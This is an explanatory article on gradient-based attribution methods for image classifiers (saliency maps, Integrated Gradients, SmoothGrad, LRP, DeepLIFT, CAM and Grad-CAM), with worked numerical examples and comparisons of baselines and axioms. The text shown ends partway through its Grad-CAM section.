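# Gradient-attribution explanations for neural networks: saliency maps, Grad-CAM++ and SHAP, and why they often highlight the same regions

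## What is a feature attribution, and what does a heatmap show?

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a trained model, one input and one of the model's outputs, and gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to that output. These parts, or features, may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review or the columns of a table. For an image, a heatmap, or attribution map, shows the numbers as colours laid out in the shape of the original. If the model classified a picture as "dog", for example, the heatmap might show a patch of red over the dog's face.

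The best-known attribution methods for neural networks are saliency maps, Grad-CAM and its successor Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, and SHAP, all introduced within a few years in the 2010s. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposes several uses for attributions, including finding faults in a network, extracting rules from it, and showing a doctor which part of a scan led to a recommendation. The methods use quite different formulas, yet their heatmaps often highlight the same regions.

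### The network, its scores and the gradient

A neural network that classifies images is a function that takes the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel and returns one number for each class it can recognise. It computes these numbers through layers of simple arithmetic, using adjustable numbers called weights that it learns from labelled examples. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presents saliency maps for a network trained on 1.2 million images, with 1,000 outputs.

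The raw output for a class is its class score, or logit, which has no fixed scale and can be negative. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Attribution methods for classifiers usually work on the score, because a class's probability also depends on the scores of all the other classes. For example, if a network with two classes scores "dog" at 5 and "cat" at 3, the probability of "dog" is about 88 percent. If the cat score drops to 1, the probability of "dog" rises to 98 percent, although the dog score has not changed. Simonyan and colleagues gave this reason for using scores when they generated artificial images to represent a class, and they also used scores for saliency maps.

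The gradient is the rate at which the class score changes when one value changes slightly and the others stay put. If making a pixel brighter by 0.01 raises the dog score by 0.03, the gradient at that pixel is about 3. An image with 50,000 pixels in three colours has 150,000 such rates, and a single backward pass through the layers (backpropagation, the procedure that training also relies on) computes all of them. Together they give a linear approximation of the network,

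$$S_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b,$$

where $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, $x$ is the list of input values, $w$ is the list of gradients and $b$ is a constant. The approximation holds close to the image in question. Further away the gradients are different.

Most of the image classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small pattern detectors across the image and records how strongly each pattern occurs at each position. Each detector produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, so a layer with 512 detectors has 512 feature maps. Detectors in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, while those in later layers tend to respond to larger things such as ears or wheels. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) explains its method with a simplified feature map in which a cell holds 1 where the layer detects the pattern and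 0 elsewhere, although real values are graded.

Feature maps preserve the layout of the image, so a cell at the upper left describes the upper left of the photograph. The maps get coarser with depth. In VGG, a standard network of the period, the last convolutional layer has maps of 14 by 14 cells, each standing for a block of roughly 16 by 16 pixels. The fully connected layers that follow lose the layout because they mix all positions together. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) therefore expect the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between meaning and location.

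With these pieces the definition of an attribution becomes exact. For a network with $N$ input values and a chosen class $c$, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define it as a list

$$R^c = [R^c_1, \dots, R^c_N],$$

one number per input value, for one class and one input. Another photograph of the same dog gets a new list, and so does the class "cat" on the same photograph. In the usual colouring, red marks features that raise the score and blue marks features that lower it, though some methods discard the sign or keep only the positive part.

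### Sensitivity and contribution

The definition doesn't specify what the numbers measure. They could measure sensitivity, which is how the output would change if a feature changed slightly, or contribution, which is how much of the output the feature accounts for compared with a situation in which it was absent.

Ancona and colleagues show the difference with a model small enough to check by hand. It predicts the capital $C$ that an investor will have after ten years from the amounts put into two investments:

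$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, and the model predicts $115,000.

| | Amount invested | Sensitivity | Contribution, compared with investing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First investment | $100,000 | 1.05 | $105,000 |
| Second investment | $1,000 | 10 | $10,000 |

The ranking reverses. An investor with a spare dollar should put it into the second investment, which returns almost ten times as much per dollar. But most of the $115,000 came from the first. (The paper prints the second contribution as $1,000. This must be a slip, since the two contributions would then fall $9,000 short of the total.)

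Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones. These terms can be confusing because elsewhere in the field, a "local" explanation is one that concerns a single prediction. Every method here is local in that sense, which is how Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the word in their survey of the whole area, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

A contribution is measured against a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. In the table, the baseline is an investor who puts in nothing. If the baseline is instead a client who puts $100,000 into the first investment and nothing into the second, the first contribution drops to zero and the second stays at $10,000. The second investment then ranks higher again, although the sensitivities have not changed. Both sets of contributions are correct, but the first accounts for the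 difference between $115,000 and nothing, and the second for the difference between $115,000 and the other client's $105,000. Each set adds up exactly to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

In a spreadsheet, zero is often a sensible value for an absent feature. It is less obvious what value a missing pixel in a photograph should have, since the network needs one in every position. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people who blame a cause always compare it with its absence. They propose the black image as the natural baseline for object recognition because the network's prediction there is near zero. For text, they suggest replacing the numbers that encode each word with zeros. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including the average of the data, samples from the training set and a blurred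 copy of the image.

The choice can visibly change a heatmap. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline a fully black pixel always gets zero, even if the network relied on the blackness of a cat's coat. The gradient at the same pixel may be large.

In the investment model, the sensitivity to each investment is the same at every amount. In a neural network, sensitivity can change with the input, and it can miss a feature's contribution altogether. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output is 0 at $x = 0$, rises to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there as $x$ increases, a flattening usually called saturation. At $x = 2$ the gradient is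 therefore zero, and a map of gradients would leave the feature blank. Measured from a baseline of $x = 0$, though, the feature accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 1.

### Three families of methods

It is convenient to sort the methods by where their numbers come from.

One family of methods takes gradients at the input. A saliency map, as Simonyan and colleagues define it, shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel. It measures sensitivity, so a pixel scores high if a small change to it would change the class score a lot. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients also start from input gradients but turn them into contributions to the class score. These methods all give every pixel a number, and their maps are detailed and often speckled.

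Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ take gradients at a late layer of feature maps instead. They use the gradients to weight each feature map for the class, add up the weighted maps and enlarge the coarse result to cover the image, where it appears as a soft blob. Because they need feature maps with a spatial layout, they are mainly used with convolutional networks, and Ancona and colleagues left Grad-CAM out of their comparison for that reason. It is not quite clear which of the two questions these methods address. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* groups Grad-CAM with methods that only show the effect of a change. But Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by activations, which looks more like measuring a contribution from zero, at the level of detected patterns rather than pixels.

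SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Each player's share is the amount they add when they join the game, averaged over all possible orders of joining. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats features as the players and the prediction as the payoff, so a SHAP value is a feature's contribution to the prediction. For a linear model with independent features, this is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average in the data, which is the investment calculation with an average client as the baseline.

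SHAP uses gradients only in some versions built for particular kinds of model. Kernel SHAP, which works on any model, runs the model many times with some features present and others replaced, and uses only the outputs. It therefore works just as well on models with no useful gradient, such as decision trees. Lundberg and Lee also describe faster, specialised versions, including Deep SHAP for neural networks.

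Other authors group these methods differently. Sarpong and Commey separate path methods, such as Integrated Gradients, from other gradient methods. They put perturbation methods, which alter the input and observe how the output changes, in their own class. *Saliency Maps* classifies SHAP as a perturbation method. These categories overlap, and some of the overlaps help explain why the heatmaps agree.

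The word "saliency" has an older meaning in vision science, where a saliency map shows how conspicuous each location in a scene is. Itti and Koch (2001) trace the idea to a 1985 model of visual attention by Koch and Ullman. *A model of saliency-based visual attention for rapid scene analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) describes a later system, patterned on the early visual system of primates, that combines image features at several scales into one map and then visits locations in order of decreasing saliency. Researchers commonly test such models against recordings of where people fix their gaze. A red balloon in a grey street is salient in this sense regardless of what anyone wants to know about the picture. Saliency as Simonyan and colleagues use the term depends on a particular network and a particular class, so the map for "bus" in the same street may ignore the balloon and highlight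 a plain part of the bus's bodywork. People often say such a heatmap shows where the network is "looking", which confuses the two meanings, because a classifier of this kind has no gaze and processes every pixel at once.

### Why similar pictures are a puzzle

Very different attribution methods can produce similar maps. Ancona and colleagues found that maps from several gradient-based methods "look surprisingly similar" on a number of tasks, and looked for conditions under which the methods are equivalent. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and an occlusion map highlighted very similar regions in a photograph of a cat and a dog, although occlusion doesn't use gradients. An occlusion map records how the class score changes as a patch covers one part of the image after another.

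Attribution methods do not always highlight the same regions. *Saliency Maps* shows a photograph of a dog beside a book. The network classifies the photograph as a greyhound. The plain gradient marks the dog and some of the area around the book, while Grad-CAM marks only the area of the book.

Two heatmaps may match because their formulas amount to the same calculation, or nearly so, in which case the second map adds little to the first. They can also match because both reflect something other than what the network learned, such as strong edges in the photograph or the coarse grid of a late layer. Selvaraju and colleagues found a warning sign of this in Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient. Its maps for "cat" and "dog" on the same photograph were nearly identical, so most of what they show cannot be specific to either animal.

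The remaining possibility is that both methods have correctly found what the network used, which may not match the outline of the object. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients highlights a cabbage butterfly and the leaf around it, and the leaf may well have helped the network recognise the butterfly. Agreement supports the heatmaps only if it arose in this way, and a reader can't tell from the two heatmaps alone whether it did.

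## How do methods based on input gradients score each pixel?

Methods based on input gradients all start by backpropagating from the class score to the image. The oldest method displays the resulting gradient. Later methods multiply it by the input, average it over many altered inputs, or change how it propagates back through the network. Most of them were designed to fix a fault in an earlier method.

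### The saliency map

The backward pass starts with the value 1 at the class score and works back to the image, multiplying by the slope of each operation on the way. In a convolutional or fully connected layer, the slopes are the weights. A ReLU has a slope of 1 if its input on the forward pass was positive and 0 if it was negative, so the backward signal passes unchanged through every ReLU that was active for this image and stops at the others. Each path from a pixel to the class score that passes only through active ReLUs contributes the product of its weights, and the gradient at that pixel is the sum of these products.

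Of the three gradients at a colour pixel, Simonyan and colleagues keep the one with the largest absolute value:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|,$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $k$ its colour. The whole map costs one forward and one backward pass.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on the object, and they tested this by using the maps to locate objects. They used the 5 percent of pixels with the largest gradients as samples of the object's colours and the 30 percent with the smallest as samples of the background. A colour-segmentation algorithm then outlined the object, since the map itself might mark only its most distinctive part. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this procedure failed on 46.4 percent of the test images, with five guesses allowed for each. The winner failed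 on 29.9 percent, but it was trained on labelled object locations, whereas Simonyan's network was not. The maps therefore contain information about where the object is, although the colour segmentation also contributed to the result.

Taking the absolute value of a gradient discards its sign, which may matter little for photographs. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a ball, which has negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is white on a dark background, though both are equally good evidence of a ball. They found that absolute values gave clearer saliency maps on ImageNet. The sign is more useful for handwritten digits that are always white on black.

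### Gradient × Input

A saliency map shows sensitivity. To get from there to a contribution, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, multiply each gradient by the input value:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

The product estimates how much the score would fall if the feature went to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. In a linear model the slope is constant, so the estimate is exact, as with the $105,000 and $10,000 in the investment example. The multiplication takes almost no extra computation, and the result keeps its sign.

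In a neural network, the slope changes as the input falls to zero. The earlier saturation example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, has a gradient of 0 at $x = 2$ because the ReLU's input is −1, where the ReLU is flat. Gradient × Input is therefore $2 \times 0 = 0$, although the output would fall by 1 if $x$ went to zero.

Gradient × Input can also give a feature too much credit. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a single ReLU with a bias of −10, which outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 9.9$, the output and the attribution are both 0. At $x = 10.1$, the output is 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so Gradient × Input assigns the feature 10.1, about a hundred times the output. The bias contributes the remaining −10, which heatmaps don't show.

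### Integrated Gradients

Both errors come from reading the slope at only one point. Integrated Gradients (IG) reads it at many points between the baseline $x'$ and the input $x$, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output to explain, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a black baseline, the images along this line are copies of the photograph at increasing brightness. Each small increase in brightness changes the score by the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient times the change in the pixel. Adding up these changes in the score gives the entire change from baseline to input, divided among the pixels, which is why IG satisfies completeness.

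In the saturation example, $x$ increases from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of this range and 0 over the second, so the average gradient is ½ and IG gives $2 \times ½ = 1$, which equals the whole change in output.

A program approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the right value, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000 because its output was far from linear. If the attributions add up to much more or less than the total that completeness requires, $m$ should be larger.

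Sundararajan and colleagues also applied IG to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions were concentrated on a few small spots that appeared to be lesions. They were positive around the rim of each spot and negative inside, so the researchers concluded that the network relied on the lesions' boundaries. A saliency map couldn't have shown this pattern, because it has no negative values.

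### The axioms behind IG

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the formula by listing properties that any attribution method should have and looking for a method that has them. They doubted that a test could show which formula was best. One common test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the network's score drops, but the score may drop just because the network wasn't trained on images damaged in this way. And when a heatmap looks wrong, either the method or the network may be at fault.

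Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. The gradient and Gradient × Input both violate this requirement, as the saturation example shows. Any method that satisfies completeness also satisfies sensitivity, because the one feature that changed must receive the entire difference in output.

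Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if their internals differ. Training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and an explanation of that function shouldn't depend on which weights training found. Input gradients, and any average of them, satisfy this requirement because they depend only on the function.

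Many methods meet these two requirements. IG belongs to a large class called path methods, which integrate gradients along some route from the baseline to the input. The route need not be straight. For instance, it could brighten the left half of the photograph before the right. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing which states that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, completeness and two further axioms. The first, sometimes called dummy, gives zero to any feature that the function does not depend on. The second is linearity, which *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) illustrates with a group of models that vote. The attributions for the group should be the weighted sum of those for its members.

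Sundararajan and colleagues add a symmetry requirement to pick out one path. If two features are interchangeable in the function, and have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they should get equal attributions. Only the straight line from the baseline to the input guarantees this for every function. On any other path, one of two such features is closer to its input value than the other at some point, and it is possible to construct a function that gives that feature a larger attribution.

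### Why raw gradients look noisy

A plain gradient map usually has bright specks scattered over it, even when the photograph shows one obvious object. Smilkov and colleagues suspect that the specks appear because the gradient fluctuates sharply over very small distances, though they acknowledge that the network may really depend on those scattered pixels.

A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces. Within each piece, the same ReLUs are active and the gradient is constant. A tiny change to the image can move it into another piece, where different ReLUs are active and the gradient jumps. Smilkov and colleagues added imperceptible noise to an image, gradually changing the original into the noisy copy. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradients at a single pixel varied by amounts that were large even compared with the strongest gradient in the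 whole image.

Depth seems to make this worse. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), a study of why very deep networks are hard to train, reports that gradients in standard networks look more like white noise as layers are added. The effect is much weaker in residual networks, where shortcuts let signals skip layers. If the same holds for gradients at the pixels of trained networks, some of the speckle in a map depends on the type of network and little on the photograph.

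SmoothGrad, the remedy that Smilkov and colleagues propose, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $M_c$ is the gradient map for class $c$, and each $\varepsilon_k$ is an independent sample of Gaussian noise. Averaging cancels fluctuations that differ in sign between copies and keeps what the copies share. A standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked best for most images, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. SmoothGrad therefore needs about 50 forward and backward passes. It can also smooth the maps from other methods, but this multiplies the number of passes, so 50 noisy copies with 50 IG steps each take 2,500 passes.

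Smilkov and colleagues looked through 200 randomly chosen images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or IG. They judged by eye and acknowledge that no ground truth exists to check a map against. A smoother map is easier to read, but if the network relies on scattered pixels, smoothing hides this. SmoothGrad doesn't fix saturation either. At $x = 2$ in the example, hardly any noisy copies fall in the sloped region below 1, so the average gradient stays near zero.

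The added noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. If a pixel is already fully white, about half of the noisy copies will give it a value brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these impossible values add new noise to the map, and estimates their proportion at up to 12.62 percent. It proposes adapting the sampling to reduce this effect.

### Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation

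Another way to get a cleaner map is to change the backward pass. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) divides noise-reduction methods into two groups: SmoothGrad and its relatives, and methods that alter backpropagation. The methods that alter backpropagation are older than SmoothGrad and were not originally meant to reduce noise.

Deconvnet comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which aimed to show what kind of input pattern excites a given feature map. The procedure picks one active unit in a late layer, sets the others in that layer to zero and runs the network in reverse to produce an image. Simonyan and colleagues compared this procedure with the ordinary backward pass layer by layer and found that the two differ only at ReLUs. The ordinary backward pass lets the gradient through a ReLU if the ReLU's forward input was positive,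 whereas Deconvnet ignores the forward input and lets the backward signal through if that signal is positive.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) that Deconvnet gave poor pictures for the higher layers of a network they had built without max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Deconvnet depends on a record of where those largest values were. Their own method, Guided Backpropagation, combines the two conditions, so a signal passes only if it is positive and the ReLU was active. The table shows what each rule lets through in four cases.

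| Entered the ReLU (forward) | Signal arriving (backward) | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Sundararajan and colleagues write in their main text that Deconvnet also needs the ReLU to be active. Their own appendix, like the formulas of Simonyan and of Springenberg, has the rule in the table.)

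Guided Backpropagation still needs only one backward pass, and it produces very sharp images. But its scores are no longer gradients, and the negative signals it discards can matter. In $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the signal reaching the ReLU in the backward pass is always −1 because the ReLU's output is subtracted. Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation both set this signal to 0, so they give $x$ a score of 0 both at $x = 2$, where the gradient is also 0, and at $x = 0.5$, where the gradient is 1.

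When Smilkov and colleagues compared maps for two objects in the same photograph, Guided Backpropagation distinguished the objects least well of the methods they tried, the same weakness seen in the cat and dog maps. A later section describes Guided Backpropagation's maps when the network's weights are random.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide the class score among the pixels instead of starting from gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the score as a quantity called relevance and passes it back layer by layer to the pixels, keeping the total the same in every layer. Keeping the total constant doesn't guarantee a sensible result, and Bach and colleagues give a rule that does so but makes every feature count in favour of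 whatever the model predicted. They therefore have each unit divide its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to it.

The epsilon rule is the usual form of this. If unit $i$ sends $z_{ij}$ (its activation times the connecting weight) to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $z_j$ is the total arriving at $j$ including the bias, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

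Suppose that a unit with a relevance of 2 and no bias receives 3 from one input and −1 from another. The total is 2, so the inputs get relevances of 3 and −1. The small number $\epsilon$ limits the relevances when the inputs nearly cancel. With 3 and −2.99, the total is only 0.01, and a relevance of 1 would turn into 300 and −299. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.1 reduces these to about 27 and −27, but loses most of the relevance that the rule is supposed to conserve.

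The z+ rule avoids the cancellation by counting only positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}\, R_j,$$

where $z^+$ is $z$ if positive and zero otherwise. In the first example above, the input that sent 3 now gets the entire relevance of 2 and the other gets nothing. The rule belongs to deep Taylor decomposition, a method from *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) that replaces one intractable approximation of the whole network with a small one for each neuron. Its maps are cleaner, but Ancona and colleagues object that it assumes away negative evidence, and they found such evidence in the tasks they studied.

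People who use LRP often apply different rules to different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, applies the epsilon rule to the fully connected layer and, to the convolutional layers, a rule with separate terms for positive and negative contributions. A description of an LRP heatmap is therefore incomplete unless it states the rules used.

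LRP needs one forward and one backward pass. Its epsilon rule doesn't solve the saturation problem in the example, although Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP with solving it. At $x = 2$ the ReLU outputs 0, so all the relevance goes to the constant 1 and none reaches $x$. For networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the epsilon rule is equivalent to Gradient × Input, as a later section shows. Ancona and colleagues found the rule unusable with some other nonlinearities, such as the sigmoid. The rule depends on the ratio of output to input, and because the sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, that ratio becomes enormous for inputs near 0.

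### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, from the two papers by Shrikumar and colleagues, keeps the single backward pass and adds a baseline, which they call the reference. The network first processes the reference and records the activation of every unit, then does the same with the actual input. For each unit there is now a difference from reference. The backward pass works as usual in the linear layers, but at each nonlinearity the Rescale rule replaces the slope with a ratio of differences, called a multiplier:

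$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x} = \frac{y - y^0}{x - x^0},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are what enters and leaves the nonlinearity, and the superscript 0 marks their values for the reference. At the pixels, the accumulated multiplier times the pixel's difference from the reference is the attribution.

With a reference of 0 in the saturation example, the ReLU's input changes by −2, from 1 to −1, and its output changes by −1, from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore ½, although the slope is 0. The function's two subtractions each contribute a factor of −1, and these cancel, so the attribution to $x$ is $½ \times 2 = 1$, the same as with IG. In the threshold example, where Gradient × Input jumped to 10.1, DeepLIFT gives 0.1.

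Shrikumar and colleagues use a version of the saturation example with two inputs, in which the output is 1 whenever the inputs add up to 1 or more. If both inputs are 1, removing either one changes nothing, so a method that removes features one at a time gives both a score of zero. DeepLIFT gives each ½. In the 2016 paper, they also trained a network to detect DNA sequences that contained both of two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In a correctly classified sequence that they plotted, DeepLIFT marked both patterns, while Gradient × Input missed GATA. They had planted the patterns, so they knew what the network ought to be using, which is rarely the case with photographs.

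DeepLIFT's weakness is that ratios of differences don't combine from layer to layer as slopes do. Its answer can therefore depend on how a function is wired up. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The outputs of $f$ and $g$ are equal for every input. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a baseline of zero, IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$. Each pair adds up to the output of 1, so checking completeness doesn't reveal the difference. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that attributions that differ in this way may carry information about the architecture as well as the function. It is unclear how much this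 matters in practice, since Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximated IG well in most of their tests. The exceptions were networks that multiply units together, as some networks for text do, and in these DeepLIFT can even violate completeness.

The Rescale rule also has trouble when a network computes the smaller of two numbers. It gives all the credit to the smaller one, although the output depends on both. To address this, Shrikumar and colleagues added the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative differences separately.

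The table collects the cost of each method and what it makes of the saturation example, where the output changes by 1.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Score for $x = 2$, baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient × Input | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20–300 | 20–300 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | about 50 | about 50 | close to 0 |
| Deconvnet, Guided Backpropagation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
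| LRP, epsilon rule | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 2 | 1 | 1 |

### Choosing a baseline for an image

The two methods that pass the test both need a baseline, and no baseline is neutral for photographs. Both give a score of zero to any pixel that matches the baseline, such as those in the black cat's coat in the earlier example. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem for a black ball on a white background.

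Suppose that the score for "ball" is linear, that pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and that a black pixel inside the ball has a weight of −2, so a darker value raises the score. With a black baseline, the pixel's attribution is $(0 - 0) \times (-2) = 0$. With a white baseline it is $(0 - 1) \times (-2) = 2$, and with a mid-grey one it is 1. The white background pixels instead get zero attribution with the white baseline, so the same network produces a map that shows only the background when the baseline is black and only the ball when it is white.

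Gradient × Input also gives no score to pixels that match its baseline, which is implicitly zero. The colour that zero represents depends on how the network's designers prepared the images. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images with the average subtracted, so zero stands for the average colour at that position, and pixels of this colour disappear from the map. A paper's "zero baseline" can therefore mean either black or the average colour, and readers have to check which.

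Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline because its score is near zero, and they also require that a baseline contain no signal. Otherwise, someone could use a photograph of a microscope, altered imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" was exactly zero, and the attributions would partly describe the microscope. A black image meets both requirements, but by their own account an image of random noise contains just as little signal. They prefer black because it may show edges more cleanly, though that isn't evidence that the resulting picture is right.

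Shrikumar and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they use black because it is the background. For DNA they average the attributions computed against several shuffled copies of the sequence. Each copy has the same letters in a different order, so the result shows what the order contributes. Averaging over several baselines also helps with images, since no pixel can match all three of a black, a white and a grey baseline. The averaged attributions add up to the input's score minus the average score of the baselines. But each added baseline requires more computation, and the user still has to choose which to use.

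Recent theory has done more to justify the path than the baseline. Sarpong and Commey report that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) derived IG from three further sets of axioms. They consider this a stronger case for the straight-line path, but note that every such proof is limited to a class of methods and a path chosen in advance. These axioms also take the baseline as given. Completeness, for example, holds for both a black image and a white one, so a user can't use the axioms to decide which of the two ball maps to believe.

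## How do Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ find the region for a class?

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ build their heatmaps from weighted feature maps and need no baseline image. Methods in this family differ mainly in how they set the weights. The oldest, class activation mapping (CAM), uses weights that are part of the network.

### CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, developed CAM for networks that end in global average pooling. This operation replaces each feature map in the last convolutional layer with its average, so a layer with 512 feature maps yields 512 numbers. One fully connected layer then turns the averages into class scores:

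$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$$

Here $A_{ij}^k$ is the activation in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, $Z$ is the number of cells in the map, and $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. Zhou and colleagues set the usual constant term to zero. The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the score is also an average over positions:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

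The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map. Suppose the feature map for ears has a weight of 3 for "dog" and the feature map for wheels has a weight of −2. A cell with an activation of 4 for ears and 1 for wheels gets $3 \times 4 - 2 \times 1 = 10$. The average of all the cells is the dog score. On a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

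Most networks of the time did not end in this way, so Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from three well-known networks, added a convolutional layer and the pooling, and retrained them on 1.3 million images. Classification accuracy usually fell by 1 to 2 percentage points. They also removed some convolutional layers to get finer feature maps, which in one network went from 7 by 7 cells to 14 by 14. In a localisation test with five guesses per image, their best network failed on 42.9 percent of the images, compared with 46.4 percent for Simonyan's saliency maps. More careful rules for drawing the boxes reduced the network's failure rate to 37.1 percent.

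Average pooling seems to help localisation. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with max pooling, classification hardly changed but localisation got worse. They argue that every part of the object the layer detects raises the average, while the maximum depends only on the strongest detection.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM computes the weights from gradients, so it works on a trained network without any change to it. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the following procedure:

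1. Choose a convolutional layer, usually the last, and run the network on the photograph to get that layer's feature maps.
2. Backpropagate from the class score as far as this layer. Every cell of every feature map now has a gradient.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map to get its weight:

$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results and replace negative totals with zero:

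$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k \Big)$$

5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph by blending smoothly between neighbouring cells.

The procedure takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. In a network with global average pooling, the gradient is the same at every cell of feature map $k$, $w_k^c / Z$ in CAM's notation. Averaging the gradients therefore leaves that value unchanged, and Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from the ReLU and a constant factor that has no effect once the software scales the colours.

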